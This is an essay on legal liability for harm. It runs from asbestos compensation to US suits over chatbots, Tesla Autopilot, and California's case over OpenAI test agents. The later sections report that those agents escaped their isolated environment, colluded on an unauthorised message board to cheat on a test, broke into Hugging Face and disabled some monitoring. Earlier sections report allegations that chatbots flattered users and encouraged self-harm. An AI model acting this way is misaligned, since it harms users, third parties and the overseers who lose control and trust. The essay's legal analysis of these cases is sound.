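French workers faced the same long delay between exposure and illness, but they depended much less on finding a solvent company to sue. The social security system recognises certain asbestos diseases as occupational, and a worker who has one of them and has done the relevant kind of work can receive benefits without proving which employer's dust caused it. These benefits cover only part of the loss. To get more from an employer, the worker must show "inexcusable" fault, which courts long limited to deliberate and exceptionally grave failings.

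In December 2000 the French Parliament created a fund that compensates asbestos victims in full, including those who inhaled the dust outside work. Victims who accept its offer give up their right to sue, and the fund can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. On 28 February 2002, less than three months before the House of Lords decided *Fairchild*, the Cour de cassation redefined inexcusable fault in a group of asbestos cases. An employer now committed it by failing to protect workers from a danger it knew or should have known about.

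The French approach suggests that much of the expense and unequal treatment in the United States was avoidable. American time limits pushed healthy people to sue, and Congress left the courts to process hundreds of thousands of claims against a shrinking group of solvent companies. Some obstacles in England were also legal, since judges removed the main one in a single decision without any advance in medicine.

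The disease also created problems that no court could have solved. By the time workers fell ill, records and employers had disappeared, and nobody could identify the fibres responsible. The French fund avoids these problems by paying victims without first establishing who was to blame, but this weakens deterrence. Most of its money comes from contributions by employers in general, so careful firms help compensate the victims of careless ones.

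Regulators could have acted before anyone fell ill and sued, but France did not ban asbestos until 1997. In 2004 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, held the state liable for failing to protect workers from asbestos dust.

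## American suits over chatbots and driver-assistance software

Families who sue over a chatbot often have a dated record of every message, whereas people who sued over asbestos had to reconstruct what they had breathed decades earlier. But American product liability law developed through cases about physical goods such as bottles, tools and cars, so judges first have to decide whether software that produces words is a product.

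### *Garcia v Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app on which users chat with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy, began using it in April 2023, soon after turning 14, and grew attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mental health declined, and he killed himself in February 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* records that his mother sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in a federal court that October. She alleged that the company knew the app's design was dangerous to minors. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

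Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. In its motion, reprinted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company made two main arguments. The first was that the First Amendment bars claims over harmful words, as courts had held for music, films and video games. The second was that product liability does not apply because the app is a service. Technology companies generally prefer the label "service", as Futurism explains. If Character.AI were only a service, Garcia could still have sued for negligence, but not under the strict rule that began with section 402A.

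Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025, fifteen months after the death. She held that the app is a product so far as a claim concerns defects in the app itself, but not so far as the claim concerns ideas or expressions within the app. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

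The judge's line between the app and ideas is clear in some cases. Failing to check users' ages is a fault in the app, and a character's gloomy opinion about life is an idea. But Garcia also complained that the chatbot presented itself as a real person and even a lover. That feature falls on both sides of the line, because the company chose to build characters that behave this way, but they do so entirely through words.

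Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech, but she left open whether it is protected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. A film-maker chooses each line of a script, but nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences that Setzer read. That is a reason to treat chatbot output differently from a film. The company said that the public has a right to receive speech, an argument that does not depend on who composed it.

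She also let claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that, before the founders left to start their own company, Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. The judge thought one could infer from this that Google knew the product was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that the court could not consider what Google might have done since to correct the problem. That limit applies to any motion to dismiss, because the judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true, though Garcia still had to prove hers later.

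### What the settlement left undecided

Character Technologies asked permission for an immediate appeal, but no appeals court ruled. On 7 January 2026, Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported that the company and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others over injuries to young users, including a second teenager's suicide. The companies did not disclose the terms.

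Because the case settled, Conway's ruling binds nobody else. Other judges may find it persuasive, but even those in the same courthouse are free to disagree with it. No court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death or whether Google shared responsibility. The next family will therefore have to argue again over whether a chatbot app is a product and whether its output is protected speech, and other developers don't know how much they would owe in damages for a similar death.

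Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company attributed its failure to high development costs. It owed more than $50 million, and Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. If nobody bid more and the company had no other assets, its creditors would receive less than 40 cents on the dollar on average. People with unsettled claims would be in much the same position as the later asbestos claimants, though this company failed about five years after its founding.

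### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The allegation resembles the farmers' complaint about spark arresters, in that both accuse a maker of leaving out an existing precaution. OpenAI answered that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

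Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, some of them brought by people who had survived. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the lawyers' allegation that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (too ready to flatter and agree with users). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves.

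Chat transcripts give these claimants a better record of what happened than most accident victims have, but causation is still hard to prove. Many were already ill or distressed when they turned to the chatbot, so a jury has to decide whether they would have come to harm anyway, and it cannot decide that from a transcript alone.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. California has allowed bystanders to claim under strict product liability since 1969, so the claim does not necessarily fail just because Adams was not the one using ChatGPT.

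Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked for that case to wait for the state proceedings, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

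California has tried to limit such conflicts. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve state cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. Coordination lets one judge rule on common questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, without merging the cases. At a hearing in July, the claimants' lawyers said the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years.

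The table shows the latest stage reported for each group of suits.

| Suits | Main allegation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated suits, California | ChatGPT encouraged suicide, self-harm or delusions | Judge began planning the proceedings in July 2026; four more suits filed in October |
| Soelberg's estate, federal court | ChatGPT contributed to his suicide | Judge refused to halt the case in April 2026 |
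| Woman with an alleged stalker, California | ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her | Temporary order in April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting, federal court | ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman | OpenAI has moved to dismiss |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting | OpenAI shares responsibility for the deaths and injuries | Seven suits filed in April 2026 |
| Florida | Deception, negligence, defective product and public nuisance | Filed in June 2026 |
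| Eight other states | Mainly false claims of safety | Filed in October 2026 |

One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described his father's case on 1 December, when it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The claims are also spreading beyond mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medication that was keeping her alive.

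The woman in the stalking case got help much sooner than the others because she asked for a court order as well as money. Within about a week of her suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented it from restoring access. Such an injunction works when the victim knows who the dangerous user is. Raine's parents could not have asked for one, because they learned of his conversations only after his death.

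### Whether OpenAI must protect strangers

On 17 April 2025 a student at Florida State University shot two people dead and wounded six. He had exchanged more than 270 messages with ChatGPT, allegedly about weapons, timing, places on campus and how to attract media attention. The family of one of the dead sued in federal court on 10 May 2026, according to Brown's *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (2026).

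Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has moved to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The argument has a sound basis in the common law, which does not usually require one person to protect another from a third person's crime. There are exceptions, such as *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient, whereas OpenAI's employees do not read most of what its hundreds of millions of users write.

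The families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have a stronger answer to this argument, because OpenAI had banned the future attacker's account months before the shooting and had not told the police. The law firm Edelson (2026), which also represents the Raines, filed seven suits for them. But if courts base the duty on what a company actually knew, a developer that monitors conversations closely will face more claims than one that does not. The same problem arises with firms that avoid searching for safer designs.

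Claimants can avoid it by challenging the product instead of the missing warning. On that theory, OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT not to help plan a shooting, whether or not anyone at the company knew about this user. The court would have to decide whether such a precaution was feasible and whether the gunman could have found the same information elsewhere.

### The states' suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts. Four allege that OpenAI deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, two allege negligence, and two allege that it sold a defective product. The other two are for fraud and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. The state wants civil penalties and an order barring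 OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

The deception counts may be easier to win than a family's claim, because the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts advertisements that present ChatGPT as trustworthy with examples of its mistakes, and quotes Altman's description of a newer model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A company could answer this kind of claim by advertising more modestly, without making the model safer.

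The Next Web compares the suits with those against opioid manufacturers, which led to very large settlements. But the nuisance claims in that litigation had mixed results. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it thought public nuisance law should not extend to the sale of lawful products.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to prepare. With Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel, and each can reach its own answer. The complaints also mention AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. California has sued separately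 over those break-ins.

### Section 230

Since 1996, Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act has protected online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection does not apply when the company helped create or develop the unlawful content.

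A chatbot composes new sentences, so it is natural to view its developer as helping to create them. Developers can reply that a model draws on text written by others and responds to what the user typed, much as a search engine displays extracts from other people's pages. That reply is weakest when the complaint is about an intimate conversation that no third party wrote.

Rulings so far do not fully support the claim by Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* did not test the defence, because Character Technologies relied on free speech and the difference between products and services. In *Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue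 Newsletter* (2026) notes that the ruling came before any findings of fact, does not bind other courts and may be overturned on appeal.

The result may depend on how claimants describe their case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees a shift in framing away from claims that treat a company as a publisher, rather than a wholesale retreat from Section 230. A complaint about missing age checks or a design that encourages dependence concerns the company's own conduct. Like Conway's ruling, this gives lawyers a reason to talk about the app rather than its words.

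Developers can also win under ordinary tort law. On 19 May 2025, two days before the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host, over false statements ChatGPT had produced about him. The court held that OpenAI's disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that the company's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent. A disclaimer protects a developer better against a claim about false information than against one about a child who became attached to a fictional character.

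### *Benavides v Tesla*

*Garcia* produced no jury verdict, but another Florida case shows how jurors can divide responsibility between a software maker and a user. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

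Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The claimants replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated what the system could do. They also had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. A German court applying the fowl pest rule would have put the burden on Tesla to explain its conduct.

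On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share, about $42.6 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled with the claimants before the trial. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla had said it would appeal.

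The driver's carelessness therefore reduced Tesla's liability but did not end it. The jury expected Tesla to plan for drivers who place too much trust in its software, much as the judges in *Larsen*, the 1968 crashworthiness case, expected carmakers to plan for collisions.

The punitive damages matter more to Tesla than the division of fault. They bring the total award against Tesla to about 5.7 times its share of the losses. By Shavell's formula, that would be the right sum if victims made Tesla pay in only about one in six such crashes. The jury did not make this calculation, and nobody knows the true proportion, although Tesla had won earlier Autopilot trials in California and settled other claims. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed its software many times in between.

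### How people divide the blame

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, but jurors may still think it is at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who gets that blame instead. They recruited 199 people in the United States online and gave each two of four invented incidents: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants divided fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer (the company that offers the system as a service). The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

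Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI system for at least one. One participant assigned the system 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data and thought the company deserved no separate blame because it was not directly involved.

The researchers examined 97 answers that had assigned some fault to the system. In 71 of them (73 per cent), some of that fault shifted to the victim, the user or both in the second round, although the deployer could have absorbed it all. This measure may exaggerate the problem, because it also counts answers that simply scaled up everyone's share. By a stricter measure that allows for such scaling, blame still moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

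Three participants each at first gave the victim of the manuscript leak 10 per cent of the fault, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. The table converts their second answers into dollars for a loss of $100,000, under a rule that deducts the victim's share and makes each defendant pay only its own.

| Second answer: victim, deployer, user | Victim is owed | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
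| 10%, 55%, 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the user has no money, the victim collects only the amount in the last column. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The same rule let Borel's widow collect from any solvent asbestos company, and here it would make the deployer owe the full amount in the middle column. The proposal would not help when jurors shift the blame to the victim alone, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers.

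Critics of joint and several liability worry that jurors will invent a little fault for a rich defendant so that the victim gets paid. In a third round, the researchers explained liability rules and showed participants the financial results as they entered their fault percentages. Participants who learned of a rule with a sharp threshold crossed it in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the thresholds raised the share of answers that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points. The effect is small, but a few participants landed exactly on the threshold, and none of those who explained their change mentioned the rule.

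The participants read short descriptions without hearing from lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The researchers also wrote two of the four accidents so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm, which makes some of the answers that did not blame it reasonable. In *Benavides*, the claimants' lawyers had three weeks to connect the software's behaviour to decisions that people at Tesla had made. Whether jurors blame "the AI" or its maker may depend on how well lawyers make that connection.

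### What companies changed after the suits

Character Technologies announced safety features for teenagers, including parental controls, after families sued. In late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) records. This precaution removed the app's main attraction for many young users. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards, and it introduced parental controls a month later.

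The timing makes it likely that the lawsuits had some influence. OpenAI had little other reason to publish its post that day, although press coverage of Raine's death added to the pressure and the company may already have been working on the changes. Character Technologies imposed its ban after the court let Garcia's case go ahead, but also after parents testified in Congress and California passed a law on companion chatbots. No public internal document shows which of these led either company to act, and both changed their products before any court had ordered them to pay.

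The suits also affected legislation. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports that seven states introduced chatbot bills in their 2025 sessions and attributes them to publicity around cases like Garcia's. The group campaigns for such laws, but its explanation is plausible, since a lawsuit gives legislators a named victim and a detailed account of what went wrong. California's law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

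The new safeguards may not work. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which cites this finding in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), wants Congress to impose a duty of care and require safety testing. At the end of November, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test whether their products harm children.

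A regulator prompted the clearest change at Tesla. In December 2023, after a federal investigation into crashes, the company recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers using Autopilot. The jury in *Benavides* reached its verdict twenty months later.

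## California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion

The suits over ChatGPT and Autopilot concern released products, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models did damage while the company was still testing them. The models were running as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and choose each step as they go. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download.

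OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack.

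Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, and that it asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The earlier weeks may matter more to a court. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI's own report traced the behaviour back more than two months before the break-in. If staff could have noticed it in May, the company will find it harder to call the attack a surprise.

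### What California wants

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, general laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, and that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public with promises of secure test environments and constant monitoring.

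Hugging Face is one of several alleged victims. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports the claim that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software, in May and June. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

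Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total depends on what counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 losses of control would bring the penalty to $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, but counting each misleading message to a customer could make it enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI therefore faces a larger financial threat from what it said about safety than from the losses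 of control, and a company can reduce that threat by promising less.

According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the large AI laboratories have found. It added that it had published both reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to other laboratories is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable because two of its tugs lacked working radio receivers. Hardly any tug company supplied them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI will also struggle to argue that it could not have known about it.

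California and OpenAI disagree about how open the company has been. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A lawsuit gives the state more ways to obtain documents and question employees under oath. Even if the case settles, legislators could learn from whatever becomes public.

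### Why a state can sue before the worst happens

Hugging Face could sue for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. That sum might be modest, and because damages cover losses that have already happened, it would not reflect the danger that the next group of agents will break into a hospital or a power company. A private claimant can seek an injunction against future harm, but only to protect its own interests. Once a victim has secured its systems and received a settlement, it has little reason to pay lawyers to protect everyone else.

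An attorney general sues on behalf of the public. Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to them, but a public official needs no injury of their own. Similarly, the Unfair Competition Law requires private claimants, but not the Attorney General, to have lost money or property. The state also has an advantage in seeking a preliminary injunction. In *IT Corp v County of Imperial* (1983), California's supreme court held that when a statute provides for an injunction and a public body shows it will probably win, judges should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

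Bonta still has to show that the danger continues, because California judges do not grant injunctions against past wrongs unless they will probably recur. OpenAI can point to its new safeguards, while Bonta can point to the 80 other incidents and to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled some of its monitoring.

An injunction must also state what the defendant has to do. An order to "test your models safely" is too vague to enforce, and one that specifies how to isolate and monitor agents could be out of date within months. A judge could appoint an outside expert to supervise the company, but that expert would be doing much of a regulator's work for only one company.

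### The record of public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a way to deal with blocked roads and foul air. One of its great successes was *Georgia v Tennessee Copper* (1907), in which Georgia sued two companies whose smelters, just across the state line, were killing its forests with sulphurous fumes. No statute covered the problem. The US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction, and during the long litigation the companies began to capture the sulphur and sell it as acid.

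Governments later tried to apply the doctrine to products sold long before, with mixed results. In California, ten counties and cities sued three companies over lead paint that was poisoning children in old houses. In 2014 a trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing the paint. An appeals court upheld their liability in 2017, but only for houses built before 1951. The companies argued that the fund was really a form of damages. The judges replied that the money would pay for removing a continuing hazard, not compensate anyone for past harm. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the first suit and four decades after a federal ban on lead paint in homes.

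Rhode Island's supreme court had rejected a similar claim in 2008 because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled for Johnson & Johnson in a 2021 opioid case for three reasons: selling a lawful product rarely violates a right that belongs to the public as a whole, the manufacturer does not control the product after the sale, and it could remain liable indefinitely.

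| Case | Alleged source of harm | Who controlled it when it did harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 1907 | Fumes from smelters | The smelting companies | State won |
| Rhode Island, 2008 | Lead paint in homes | Property owners | State lost on appeal |
| California, 2017 | Promotion of lead paint for home interiors | Property owners | Governments won for homes built before 1951 |
| Oklahoma, 2021 | Marketing of opioids | Doctors and patients | State lost on appeal |
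| California v OpenAI, filed 2026 | Agents in testing | OpenAI, which was running them | Undecided |

Bonta's case looks more like the smelter cases than the opioid cases on the question of control. OpenAI was running the agents for its own research, had not sold them to anyone, and could have switched them off. This also makes the nuisance claim stronger than Florida's over ChatGPT, a product that customers use.

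The harder question is whether OpenAI interfered with a public right. California's code requires a public nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and a break-in at one company is normally a private wrong. Bonta argues that any service connected to the internet could be attacked next. A California court may accept this, since the judges in the lead paint case found a public interest in the safety of children inside private homes. But that hazard was already present in the homes, whereas most of the public has so far faced only a risk of intrusion.

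The lead paint judges also required proof that the companies had actually known about the danger, which is why Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

### Foreseeing what an agent will do

Negligence law does not hold defendants liable for freak results, but only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. A driver who speeds past a school is liable for hitting a child even if nobody could have guessed why the child ran out.

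Whether the harm an agent causes was foreseeable depends on how a court describes it. It was foreseeable that agents with hacking skills might hack somebody if they got out, but much less foreseeable that hundreds of them would organise themselves on a message board and attack this particular company to do better on a test. Bonta uses the first description and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He relies partly on OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

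The first description seems right for this case, because the isolated environment existed to prevent exactly this kind of harm. A company that builds such an environment can hardly say it never imagined an escape. But other agents may cause kinds of harm that nobody foresaw. The law professor Ryan Calo warned in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that machines whose behaviour surprises their makers could leave courts with victims but nobody legally to blame.

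Scholars have proposed several ways around the problem. David Vladeck, in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), suggested holding manufacturers of driverless cars strictly liable for accidents nobody can explain. Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), would have courts compare the machine's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in its place. A human security tester who broke into another company to get a better score would plainly have acted unreasonably, so under this test OpenAI would be liable whether or not it had foreseen the act. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They compare AI programs to agents working for a human principal, and would hold the people and companies behind the programs to objective standards of behaviour because the programs themselves have no intentions.

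The comparison with employment is attractive because an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, even acts the employer had forbidden. OpenAI might reply that these agents had abandoned their task, and that an employer is not liable when a driver takes the van on a private trip. That reply is weak if the agents broke in to score well on the test OpenAI had set.

Under each of these proposals, liability would no longer depend on what developers had foreseen, so they would also have less reason to avoid investigating their models' risks. Bonta has already used OpenAI's disclosures against it. A rule that ignores foresight is simplest to apply when one company both trains and runs the agent, as here. If a customer had run the agent, a court would have to decide whether the customer or the developer was the "employer".

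The difficulty also decreases with each incident. After July 2026, no developer can plausibly say it could not foresee a break-in by an agent it was testing.

### The suit to halt development

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court for a far more drastic order. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want it to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better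 AI systems.

As private claimants, the nonprofits must show an injury of their own. They say they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the threats from AI. This argument has a good chance of succeeding, because in 2023 California's supreme court allowed a doctors' association to sue a health insurer on a similar basis, provided that the diverted resources were not just the cost of the lawsuit.

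The nonprofits face more trouble with the remedy. No statute forbids developing superintelligence, so they argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, including computer systems. As evidence of the danger, they quote the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Anyone weighing expected harm would find that risk intolerable, but a judge who asks whether the harm will probably happen could find it too low. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urges caution about whether anyone can sue to prevent such a disaster.

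California judges can also refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law that would draw them into complex economic policy. An appeals court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v PacifiCare* (2001), where a hospital's owner objected to how an insurer had shifted financial risk to a group of doctors. The judges said deciding the claim would mean deciding how to finance health care, which was the legislature's job. A halt to AI development raises much larger questions. A judge would have to weigh possible catastrophe against lost medical research, and would have no power over laboratories in China.

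The US Supreme Court took a similar view of climate change in *American Electric Power v Connecticut* (2011), when several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' emissions. The Court unanimously refused, noting that an expert agency was better equipped to set such limits than judges, who cannot commission research and see only the evidence the parties bring. But its legal ground for refusing was that Congress had already given the task to an agency under the Clean Air Act. Congress has given no agency the task of limiting AI development, so the nonprofits can argue that nobody will decide the matter if the court refuses to.

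Bonta's suit avoids most of these objections because a judge can order OpenAI to contain its experiments without deciding whether they should take place.

### What legislators were doing

Since January 2026, a California statute has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The statute counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in does not clearly qualify, although it might fall under another category. California's general nuisance law, codified in 1872, does not require death or bodily injury.

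Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Bonta sued. A broad bill was pending, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic among others (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Senators had also introduced separate bills to expand and to limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court for defective designs or missing warnings. That would settle the question left open in *Garcia*, though the bill fits a product on the market better than a model in testing. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough information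 about those systems.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only after persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Judges would have kept a central role, but even the Hugging Face attack might not have met that standard of proof. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to revise that wording after safety campaigners objected.

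Earlier attempts to override state law had failed or fallen short. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

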